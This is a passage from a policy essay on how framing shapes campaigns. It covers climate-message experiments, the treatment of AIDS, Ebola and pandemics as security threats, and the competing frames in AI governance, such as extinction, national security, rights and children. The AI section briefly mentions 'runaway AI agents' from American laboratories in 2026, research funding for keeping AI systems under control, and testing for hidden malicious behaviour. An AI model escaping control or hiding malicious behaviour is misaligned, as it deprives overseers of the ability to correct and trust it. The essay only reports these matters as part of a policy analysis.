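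Some of these effects are probably false positives. With four sources, two warnings and seven outcomes, Bolsen and colleagues made 56 comparisons in the full sample. Chance alone would make five or six significant at the lenient 10 percent level they used. They report 13, so the messenger very likely has some effect, but any single result could be due to chance.

The experiments also produced different results for military sources. Singh and Swanson's security paragraph named the Department of Defense but still provoked a backlash among Republicans. They may have read the text as coming from the Obama administration, which ran the department in 2015, whereas Bolsen and colleagues referred only to "military leaders".

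A campaign that wants Republican leaders to demand action on climate change has to find real ones, who risk criticism from their own side, whereas an experimenter can invent them. Bernard Lown had similar difficulty finding a Soviet partner for the doctors' campaign.

### Concern that does not lead to action

Campaigns usually need people to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a legislator. Levine and Kline, in *When Does Self-Interest Motivate Political Engagement?*, argue that a warning about health can make people more worried but less active. A message about new health threats reminds people already coping with illness how little time and energy they have to spare, so they may care more about the issue but still decide they can't get involved.

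In May 2016, Levine and Kline tested health framing with a national environmental organisation. They emailed 100,708 addresses, targeting women over 30, with a request to sign a petition for clean energy. Some recipients got a basic message. Others got the same message with a passage about either how climate change would harm health or how clean energy would improve it.

| Email | Recipients | Signatures | Rate |
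| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic message | 33,565 | 321 | 0.96% |
| With health risks | 33,589 | 269 | 0.80% |
| With health benefits | 33,554 | 366 | 1.09% |

The warning about health reduced signatures by about a sixth. The passage on benefits appeared to increase them by about a seventh, but that difference could more easily be due to chance. Few people signed, as is normal for unsolicited email, but the experiment measured real decisions, which almost none of the others did.

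The emails could not show whether illness was the reason, so Levine and Kline surveyed 526 people that November and asked whether they or a family member had experienced a health emergency in the past year. Among the 41 percent who had, the warning raised concern about climate change by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 but cut the share who joined an environmental group's mailing list from 34.9 to 18.2 percent. Among everyone else, the warning did not reduce sign-ups.

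This fits the theory, but only about 70 people with a health emergency read each message. Among those who read the basic message, people with a health emergency also joined nearly twice as often as people without an emergency, a difference that Levine and Kline left to later research. If their 34.9 percent joining rate was high by chance, the fall to 18.2 percent exaggerates the effect of the warning. The email experiment is the stronger evidence that health warnings can reduce participation, but the explanation remains tentative.

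Doctors who campaign against nuclear weapons usually describe injuries that nobody has yet suffered, so their warnings may not remind people of their own troubles in the same way. The problem could be more serious for campaigns that rely on people who became ill after nuclear tests, because these people have an unusually strong reason to act but may have little energy for campaigning.

### How opposite effects cancel

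An average effect of zero can mean that a frame affected nobody, or that it pushed different people in opposite directions. To tell these apart, Lindahl, Engström and colleagues surveyed 12,325 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden for *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions* (2026). Respondents rated three European Union policies from 1 to 7: much more renewable energy, better energy efficiency and a minimum tax on energy for heating and transport.

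Beforehand, half of the respondents read that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had contributed to energy shortages and high prices, so it was important to secure the energy supply. The other half read that floods and droughts had contributed to food shortages and high prices, so it was important to avoid future climate change. The researchers expected the energy-security frame to win more support. Support averaged 4.79 under that frame and 4.76 under the climate frame, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

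Respondents also said which crisis of the past decade had most changed the way they looked at their future. This divided them into five groups. The average effect of a frame depends on the size of each group and the effect on its members:

average effect = Σ (sⱼ × δⱼ)

Here sⱼ is group j's share of the population, δⱼ is the frame's effect on that group, and Σ means the sum of the products over all groups. Each effect below is the group's support under the climate frame minus its support under the energy-security frame.

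| Crisis that mattered most | Share | Effect of climate frame | Share × effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | 24.2% | +0.241 | +0.058 |
| Energy | 17.4% | +0.092 | +0.016 |
| Health | 17.2% | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Immigration | 19.9% | −0.173 | −0.034 |
| The economy | 21.3% | −0.316 | −0.067 |
| All respondents | 100% | | −0.027 |

The climate and energy groups together add about 0.07 to the average, and the immigration and economy groups subtract about 0.10. The net difference is −0.03, which matches the gap between 4.79 and 4.76. A campaigner who saw only the averages would conclude that the choice of frame didn't matter.

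The choice of frame affected how divided people were. After adjusting for country and attitudes to the European Union, support was 0.76 of a point higher in the climate group than in the economy group under the energy-security frame, and 1.31 points higher under the climate frame. The climate frame raised support mainly where it was already high and reduced it where it was low. That may suit an organisation that wants to motivate its members, but a government that needs a broad coalition has reason to prefer the energy-security frame.

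The formula also shows that a frame can work in one country and fail in another because the mix of groups differs. In Poland, where the economy group was the largest at 31 percent, the same group effects would give an average of about −0.08. In Italy, where more people put climate change first, the average would be almost exactly zero. Even the Polish figure is tiny on a seven-point scale, so the mix would have to be very uneven to produce a large average effect.

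Lindahl and colleagues did not include a control group that read neither introduction. The −0.316 figure could therefore mean that the climate text put off people worried about the economy, that the energy text won them over, or some of both. People who put the economy first made up 22.4 percent of those who read the energy text and 20.2 percent of those who read the climate text, a bigger difference than random assignment would normally produce in a sample this size. The introduction may have influenced which crisis some respondents named, which would make the group effects less reliable.

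Chu and Yang (2020), in *Their Economy and Our Health*, found that a public health frame polarised American liberals and conservatives more than an economic frame did, both in how they saw the risk and in the policies they supported. This is evidence against the common hope that a health frame is politically neutral.

But some of these group differences may be due to chance. Fesenfeld, Wicki and Bernauer (2024), in *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*, re-analysed ten studies that had looked for differences between parties and found that the differences were often not robust. This concern applies less to Lindahl and colleagues, who registered their groups and predictions in advance. The large backlash that Singh and Swanson found among Republicans deserves more caution.

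### How large framing effects usually are

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing of all kinds. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. The effects were small in more realistic experiments where frames competed. Effects on behaviour were negligible.

By a common convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small and 0.5 is medium. The two averages in the European experiment differed by about 0.02 standard deviations. The economy group, which reacted most, moved by only about 0.22. These effects are below the usual range for political framing, as one would expect if people have already heard a lot about climate change.

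An older meta-analysis, *Message Framing and Climate Change Communication*, reported more encouraging results for climate messages. It combined ten studies and found small to medium effects for environmental, economic and moral frames, and a weaker effect for public health. Ten studies are very few, and published experiments probably overstate how well framing works. Fesenfeld and colleagues mapped 121 experiments on climate and environmental framing, most of which reported significant effects. Their survey of the researchers suggested that null results, when published, usually appeared alongside significant ones, so experiments that found only null results may have gone unpublished.

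A registered report reduces this problem because the journal accepts the plan before anyone knows the results. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. The effects varied little between Democrats and Republicans, which is further reason to doubt that frames regularly backfire with one party.

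Climate messages also change beliefs, such as whether climate change is happening, more than they change attitudes to policy, according to a summary of 76 persuasion experiments by Climate Advocacy Lab, an American group that supports campaigners. McCright and colleagues' security argument, for example, changed a belief by a full point but did not change support for emissions cuts.

### Applying the results to nuclear weapons

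A frame that raises support by two points could still decide a close referendum, and changing a message is easy. But the climate experiments give no good reason to expect that switching from a security frame to a health frame, or from health to rights, will by itself create a majority for a policy that most people oppose. They better support choosing a frame for a particular audience, finding a speaker whom that audience trusts, and counting signatures or donations as well as opinions.

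Messages about nuclear weapons may have larger effects than messages about climate change, because fewer people have settled views on nuclear weapons. Bernauer and McGrath's idea of pre-treatment would explain why official objections to the nuclear ban treaty shifted Americans' opinions far more than any strategy in the climate megastudy did, but had no measurable effect in Japan.

Most of these experiments also leave out one of the main effects of a new frame in politics, which is that it often brings a new remedy with it. The fallout campaign, for example, helped make a ban on atmospheric tests an acceptable answer, and an experiment that asked everyone about the same treaty would have missed this. Lindahl and colleagues kept the three energy policies the same and changed only the reason for them, which is the right way to isolate the effect of a reason but can't capture a change in remedy.

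## Pandemics: a health problem recast as a security threat

While many opponents of nuclear weapons were trying to move away from the security frame, health advocates were adopting it. From 2000 they told governments that diseases such as AIDS and Ebola endangered armies and states as well as patients. They had one advantage over disarmament campaigners, because no defence ministry claims to need a virus to deter attack. The frame got them access to heads of government and probably some money. It also led poorer countries to ask whose security they were protecting.

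### AIDS at the Security Council

On 10 January 2000 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on a disease, AIDS. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador, had arranged it, and Vice-President Al Gore chaired it. Advocates of treating AIDS as a security issue made two main claims. The first was that the disease would weaken African armies, because soldiers supposedly had far higher infection rates than civilians, and that peacekeepers would carry it between countries. The second was that the deaths of so many officials, teachers and parents would push fragile states towards collapse.

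In July the Council unanimously adopted the US-sponsored Resolution 1308, its first on a health issue, according to the United Nations (2000). The UN Security Council's *S/RES/1308 (2000)* warns in its preamble that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". The Council's requests were mild. It asked governments to consider voluntary testing and counselling for troops going on peacekeeping missions, and asked the UN to train peacekeepers in prevention.

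Many scholars treat this resolution as the moment when governments accepted AIDS as a security threat. Simon Rushton doubts this, and finds that security never became the dominant way of discussing the disease within the UN. The resolution's wording supports his view. The phrase "may pose a risk" is weaker than the finding of a threat to international peace that the Council must make before it can impose sanctions or authorise force. The United Nations (2011) later put the claim more strongly, describing the Council's second resolution on AIDS, passed that year, as reaffirming a commitment to address the pandemic "as a threat to international peace and security".

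The claims about armies and states held up badly. In 2006 Alan Whiteside, Alex de Waal and Tsadkan Gebre-Tensae reviewed the evidence on African armies and found little support for the more alarming predictions. HIV rates among soldiers were not always higher than among civilians, partly because recruits are young and some armies test them. Botswana, where about one adult in four had HIV, remained one of Africa's most stable democracies. Treatment began to reach many African patients from about 2003, so nobody knows what would have happened over another twenty years without it.

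### Cheaper drugs and a "work of mercy"

Spending on AIDS in low- and middle-income countries rose from under $2 billion in 2001 to about $10 billion in 2007. The timing is consistent with the Security Council debate having caused the increase, but equally consistent with two other explanations.

One is the fall in the price of drugs. A year's treatment cost more than $10,000 per patient in 2000, and in February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered it to a medical charity for $350. The other is activism. South Africa's Treatment Action Campaign and its allies abroad argued that patients had a right to medicines. In April 2001 their protests helped push 39 drug companies to drop a lawsuit against a South African law on cheaper medicines.

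George W. Bush drew on both changes in January 2003, when he announced the largest programme, $15 billion over five years. He called it "a work of mercy" and told Congress that the annual cost of the drugs had fallen from $12,000 to under $300. At the lower price, a million dollars could treat more than 3,300 people for a year instead of 83. Evangelical Christians, an important part of Bush's coalition, had also lobbied for the money. But the law Congress passed that May listed political instability and infected peacekeepers among its reasons, so the security argument may have persuaded some members whom the moral argument had not.

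The security frame probably accounts for most of the early attention to AIDS. Peter Piot, who then headed the UN's AIDS programme, regarded the January 2000 meeting as a turning point because AIDS had reached the Security Council, which foreign ministers took seriously. Activism and cheaper drugs better explain why the funding later went to treating millions of civilians, since a programme designed around Resolution 1308 would have started with soldiers.

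### Elbe's dilemma

Stefan Elbe, a scholar of international relations, argued that recognising the security dimensions of AIDS would help bring the response up to the scale of the pandemic, and that armed forces could help reduce transmission because soldiers both caught and spread the virus. But in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* Elbe weighed the expected gains in awareness and money against several dangers.

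Security language can move the response away from community groups and towards military and intelligence organisations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. It also makes help depend on the donor's national interest. A government can give its soldiers and officials priority for drugs, arguing that the state cannot function without them. Calling the illness an overwhelming threat also works against the long effort to have people with HIV treated like anyone else. Elbe thought securitization theory could not settle whether the gains were worth these risks.

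Resolution 1308 did not lead to most of the feared coercion, and even its testing of peacekeepers was voluntary. The warning about national interest looks better founded, but it also applies to other frames. Bush had presented the US AIDS programme as charity, yet in 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid, which interrupted AIDS treatment in several countries.

In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark consider limiting the damage by reserving the word "security" for pathogens that spread rapidly. This rule would exclude HIV, the disease for which advocates first took the argument to the Council.

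### Indonesia withholds its influenza samples

Influenza changes constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. For about fifty years, governments had sent them to laboratories working with WHO, which analysed them and made suitable strains available to manufacturers. In late 2006 Indonesia, which the deadly H5N1 bird flu had hit hard, stopped sending samples, reportedly in response to an Australian company's development of a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, according to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*. WHO also acknowledged that some users had sought patents on modified viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them.

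Indonesia complained that poor countries gave their viruses away, companies in rich countries turned them into products, and the poor countries then could not afford to buy them. In a pandemic, it argued, poor countries would be the last to get the products. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* reports that other developing countries supported Indonesia. Indonesia only partly resumed sharing its viruses in September 2007.

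Western governments feared detecting a pandemic late and setting a precedent by giving in to "viral blackmail", a phrase quoted in *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests*. That fear was reasonable, but it made the arrangement look like an early-warning system in which Indonesia supplied the warning and other people got the vaccine. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, suggested that the United States might use the samples to make weapons, and pointed out that a database at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory held genetic data on the virus. No evidence supported the accusation, which was also popular with Indonesian voters. But people more readily believe such a charge when governments discuss a disease in the language of defence.

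Withholding the samples also put Indonesians at risk, since they would probably have been among the first to catch a new strain. In the interview *Marion Koopmans*, the Dutch virologist rejects withholding data but concedes that the Indonesians "had a point regarding affordability".

Indonesia's legal claim to own its viruses under the Convention on Biological Diversity failed, but its refusal to share them partly succeeded. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a framework under which countries that share influenza viruses receive benefits such as vaccines, antiviral drugs and help with building their own production. The virologist Malik Peiris, in *One world, one health*, calls the framework a start, but says it has not solved the problem and covers only influenza. It came two years too late for the 2009 influenza pandemic, when rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance and poorer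 ones had to wait for donations.

Arguments about fairness had existed for decades, but they led to a negotiation only once Indonesia held something that rich countries believed their own safety depended on. The security framing that Indonesia resented was therefore also the source of its bargaining power.

### The 2014 Ebola resolution

In June 2014 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that Ebola was out of control in West Africa, but governments did little. On 2 September the charity's president, Joanne Liu, asked them to send military teams trained for biological hazards, although the charity normally keeps its distance from armies. She said the soldiers should not enforce quarantines or control crowds.

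On 18 September the Security Council adopted Resolution 2177, in which it found that the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. It had never made that finding about AIDS. A record 130 states co-sponsored the resolution, and the UN set up its first emergency health mission. Barack Obama had announced two days earlier that about 3,000 American troops would go to the region, so the resolution did not cause that decision, but it probably helped bring other governments into the response.

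The troops flew in supplies and trained health workers, but the treatment centres they built, their most visible work, opened late. The New York Times reported in April 2015 that nine of the eleven centres in Liberia never received an Ebola patient, because the epidemic was already shrinking when they opened.

Liberia used coercion before the Security Council met. In August 2014 Liberian soldiers and police sealed off West Point, a crowded district of Monrovia, and fired on protesters. A fifteen-year-old boy died. The government lifted the quarantine after ten days. The Council did not endorse such measures, and in Resolution 2177 it asked governments to lift general travel and border restrictions. In this case, a security body argued for fewer emergency powers. Despite the resolution, Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected countries.

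The Council was much slower over COVID-19. WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020, but the Council did not adopt a resolution on it until 1 July, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention WHO. Advocates who bring a disease to the Council also expose the response to disputes among its permanent members.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The problem Indonesia had complained about recurred on a larger scale during COVID-19, when poorer countries shared samples and data quickly but waited longest for vaccines. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes the agreement's purpose as making the world "safer and more equitable".

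The security argument underlies the duties to prevent and watch for outbreaks and to share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences rapidly. The equity argument produced the commitment to share the resulting benefits, which Article 12 places "on an equal footing" with sharing pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would donate at least 10 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests and reserve a further 10 percent for WHO at cost, according to Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*.

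Rights arguments had less practical effect. The agreement lists respect for human rights among its principles but includes no procedure by which a patient could claim a vaccine. Under another clause, WHO has no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination, as opponents had warned the treaty would allow. The clause restricts only WHO, so it does not protect citizens from lockdowns ordered by their own government.

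None of this is in force. Governments cannot sign the agreement until they finish an annex on how pathogens will be exchanged for benefits, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two proposals under discussion. The Africa Group wants supplying countries to keep control of their samples and raw data, and users to accept binding obligations early. The European Union wants to connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with several routes of access. Both proposals include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, binding contracts and a permanent identifier for tracing each sample. They differ mainly on who holds the data and when users must start giving something in return.

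The history of COVID-19 supports both sides. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later, without needing a physical sample. A contract that every user had to sign first might have delayed this work. But once a sequence is public, the country that supplied it has nothing left to bargain with, which is why more than 80 developing countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025. The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, calls this approach "transactional" and told the European Parliament that the annex was holding the whole agreement hostage. The EU's concern about small companies and early research has some force, but Zampetti's complaint about ideology is weaker, since a supplier that lost out last time has practical reasons to want a contract.

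Governments may also want to hide an outbreak because they fear blame or lost trade, as *Data, disease and diplomacy* notes. In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days many richer countries banned flights from southern Africa. A government that expects such bans will want more than goodwill in return for early warning.

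The September 2026 round of PABS negotiations ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that positions converged somewhat but a few delegations saw no reason to rush. In November, governments again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

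Diplomats at the UN General Assembly tried to put all the arguments into one text. The July draft, United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), refers to "global health security", to everyone's right to the highest attainable standard of health, and to the inequities of COVID-19. The United States and a few others blocked consensus in September. The Assembly then adopted the non-binding declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Argentina and Israel voting against, as Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) reports. Mentioning security did not make the rest of the text acceptable to the United States, whose representative had objected to "divisive ideologies" and to the references to the annex talks.

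### Would anything else have moved leaders?

People who defend the security frame argue that presidents do not attend health assemblies and that no other frame would have got their attention. The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa is good evidence for this view, because months of medical warnings had failed to get leaders to act. AIDS is weaker evidence, since George W. Bush could justify the largest AIDS programme as an act of mercy.

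Even in 2014, fear may have mattered more than the choice of words. By the time governments acted, Ebola had infected American aid workers and a traveller had carried it to Lagos, Africa's largest city. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, roughly fifty times as many as died in the whole West African epidemic, yet the Council has never declared it a threat to peace. Ebola cases were doubling every few weeks, which justified urgency. But framing that relies on alarm directs attention to diseases that might reach powerful countries, even when others reliably kill more people elsewhere.

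The alarm also has to be raised again for each outbreak. In May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak, which became the fastest-growing on record. In August António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, complained of a "virus of indifference". Xinhua's *UN chief regrets lack of int'l attention to Ebola, calls for action* (2026) reported that donors had covered only 48 percent of a $2.13 billion response plan. The Security Council discussed the outbreak in September, at a meeting about the war in the east of the country.

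A lack of US government funding does not seem to be the whole explanation. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that the United States had funded the response at least as fast as in earlier outbreaks. The country had also closed USAID, the aid agency that helped run the earlier responses. KFF calls the consequences of the closure unknown, but there may be fewer people ready to use emergency money even when it arrives on time.

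The response needed some security in the ordinary sense. On 15 July young people vandalised a treatment centre near Nyakunde, in Ituri province. UN peacekeepers opened a base there the next day so that health workers could continue, according to Global Issues' *After an Ebola centre was attacked, peacekeepers moved in next door* (2026). But during the country's 2018–20 epidemic, armed escorts made some residents more suspicious of the health teams, and people who distrust a clinic hide their sick relatives from it. WHO (2026) reported that the new epidemic had passed 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by 17 November 2026.

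## Artificial intelligence: national security, extinction and everyday harm

People who want governments to control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have not settled on a single frame. Since 2023 they have described it as a possible cause of human extinction, a threat to national security, a danger to rights, a hazard to children and a drain on electricity and water. Governments have acted most on the national security frame, and their strictest measures so far restrict a rival country's access to AI chips. Messages about jobs and children seem to do better with the American public than messages about extinction.

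### The competing frames

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Entman's terms, the statement is only part of a frame because it identifies a problem but no culprit or specific remedy. That made it easy to sign, even for people building the systems. Pauling's 1958 petition, by contrast, asked governments to stop testing bombs, so nobody who ran a test programme could have signed it.

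The extinction statement got attention. Britain announced an international summit on AI safety the following week. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries including the United States and China acknowledged that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm.

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), frames a similar worry as a security problem. It separates catastrophic risks, which demand a state's highest level of response, from existential risks, which would overwhelm every state. It recommends that national security officials concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons developed with AI, a financial collapse caused by automated trading, or an accidental exchange of weapons. It treats these as less speculative and closer to problems the government already works on.

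CNAS also argues that an AI catastrophe is especially likely to start in China, because the government there is speeding up development, has handled past crises badly and censors news of accidents. The point about censorship is fair, but American companies were building most of the leading systems, and the runaway AI agents that alarmed Americans in 2026 came from American laboratories. CNAS supports more testing of AI models, but warns officials against focusing so much on worst cases that the United States falls behind in a "strategically indispensable" technology.

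The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. Governments that join must ensure that their use of AI respects human rights, give people a way to challenge serious violations, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with those rights. This works well for someone wrongly refused a benefit by a faulty algorithm, because there is an identifiable victim and a responsible authority. The convention is much less useful against a catastrophe, because it does not cover national defence and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It therefore leaves out many of the uses that CNAS worries about.

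The health and child-safety frame also starts with harm to particular people. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with a chatbot, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In October, California required companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

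Opponents of data centres use the environmental frame. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5 percent of the world's total, and expected the figure to more than double by 2030. Residents also object to noise, water use, higher bills and exhaust from gas turbines. A campaign that blocks a data centre could slow AI development a little even if the campaigners care only about their water supply. But a company can usually answer the complaint by building somewhere else or buying cleaner power, and then carry on, just as nuclear testing continued after it moved underground.

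### Renaming the safety institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

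Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", while eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new focus a significant departure from the original mandate. Both are partly right, because Britain dropped bias from the institute's remit but kept the risk that extinction campaigners care about most. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias. He added that the government could not ignore risks that come "from the models themselves", rather than from people misusing them. That July, the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control.

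The institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory worried AI Now (2025), an American research organisation critical of the industry. AI Now saw the partnership as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence, and argued that the models' cyber vulnerabilities threaten national security. Through such a partnership, an institute that tests AI because of its dangers can also help the armed forces decide how to use it.

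On 3 June 2025, it was announced that the American institute would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that does not contain the word "security". The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But most of the centre's new tasks concerned security. It was to test models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, and assess international competition in AI. It was also to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes the change as a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

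Testing expanded for a while. In May 2026 the centre agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, adding to its renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach, which was to innovate rapidly without guardrails to beat China.

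An executive order of 2 June gave roles in AI security to the Treasury secretary and the director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service. A week later, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order.

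In November, the Associated Press found that the centre had still not resumed publishing. The report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cites two unnamed former officials who say that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre now had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

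Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the reported order in a letter released on 30 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued for publication partly on grounds of rivalry with China, praising the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and for exposing their security weaknesses. An official who accepts this argument could publish the tests of Chinese models and keep the American results secret.

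The administration has also kept its rules for testing AI secret. It finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August, but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. It later declined to give key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

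Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed report on how a model helps to make a pathogen could help somebody make one, but this does not explain why the framework itself has to be secret. Britain's institute kept publishing after it put "security" in its name, so the security frame does not inevitably lead to secrecy. Critics of securitization had warned in general terms about secrecy and executive power, and the American case fits their warning much better than the British one.

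### Chip controls and talks with China

The strictest measures the security frame has produced are export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, arguing that they could support military modernisation and weapons of mass destruction. Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

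Two months earlier, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

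The measure aimed at a rival is a legal requirement with penalties, while the shared measures are talks and a way for the two countries to warn each other. None of these measures limits how powerful an AI system either country may build.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) offer some evidence in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that the choice of security language matters here. They analysed 25 American texts from government, scientific organisations and the media. Like Hobson and Corry, they separate threats from risks. Writers use the language of threat to identify an adversary and call for urgent action, and the language of risk to argue for precautions. The researchers labelled passages by subject and counted how often the labels appeared together. The rates in the table are calculated from their counts.

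| Label | Passages | Also about regulation | Also about militarization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | 1,135 | 66 (5.8%) | 27 (2.4%) |
| Threat | 383 | 7 (1.8%) | 11 (2.9%) |
| Adversary | 255 | 1 (0.4%) | 18 (7.1%) |

Writers who discussed risk were about three times as likely to mention regulation as those who discussed threats, and passages about adversaries almost never mentioned it. This pattern supports Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells' conclusion that managing risks leaves more room for cooperation than identifying enemies. But the counts measure only which subjects writers connect, not what governments do as a result, and 25 selected texts are a small sample.

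The controls are stronger than the talks for other reasons too. Washington can restrict exports by itself, whereas a shared limit needs Beijing's consent and a way to check that both sides comply. The controls have had four years to develop, and the new dialogue less than three months. Security arguments have led to shared limits before. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and agreed to the partial test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis.

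Supporters of the chip controls argue that they also help with safety, since a large lead would let American companies slow down without being overtaken. That works only if somebody makes the companies slow down, and a government that wants to beat China has a reason to let them keep going. The controls are also not consistently strict. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

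At home, the United States has mostly relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", and in early November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. A partial answer came on 3 December, when the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

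The evidence therefore partly supports the claim that the security frame favours rivalry. The frame has made it easier for a country to restrict a rival than to set binding limits on its own companies, but it has not prevented talks.

### Jobs, children and extinction in a message test

The public responds differently. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

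This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose instead of rating every message highly. The simplest score for a message is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

In this test, each message would have appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people chose as most compelling 1,050 times and least compelling 700 times would score +0.1.

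Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Respondents tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The messages about children were the most consistent, while the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

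Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives. They acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations on AI messages. They also note that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only after news of Adam Raine's death.

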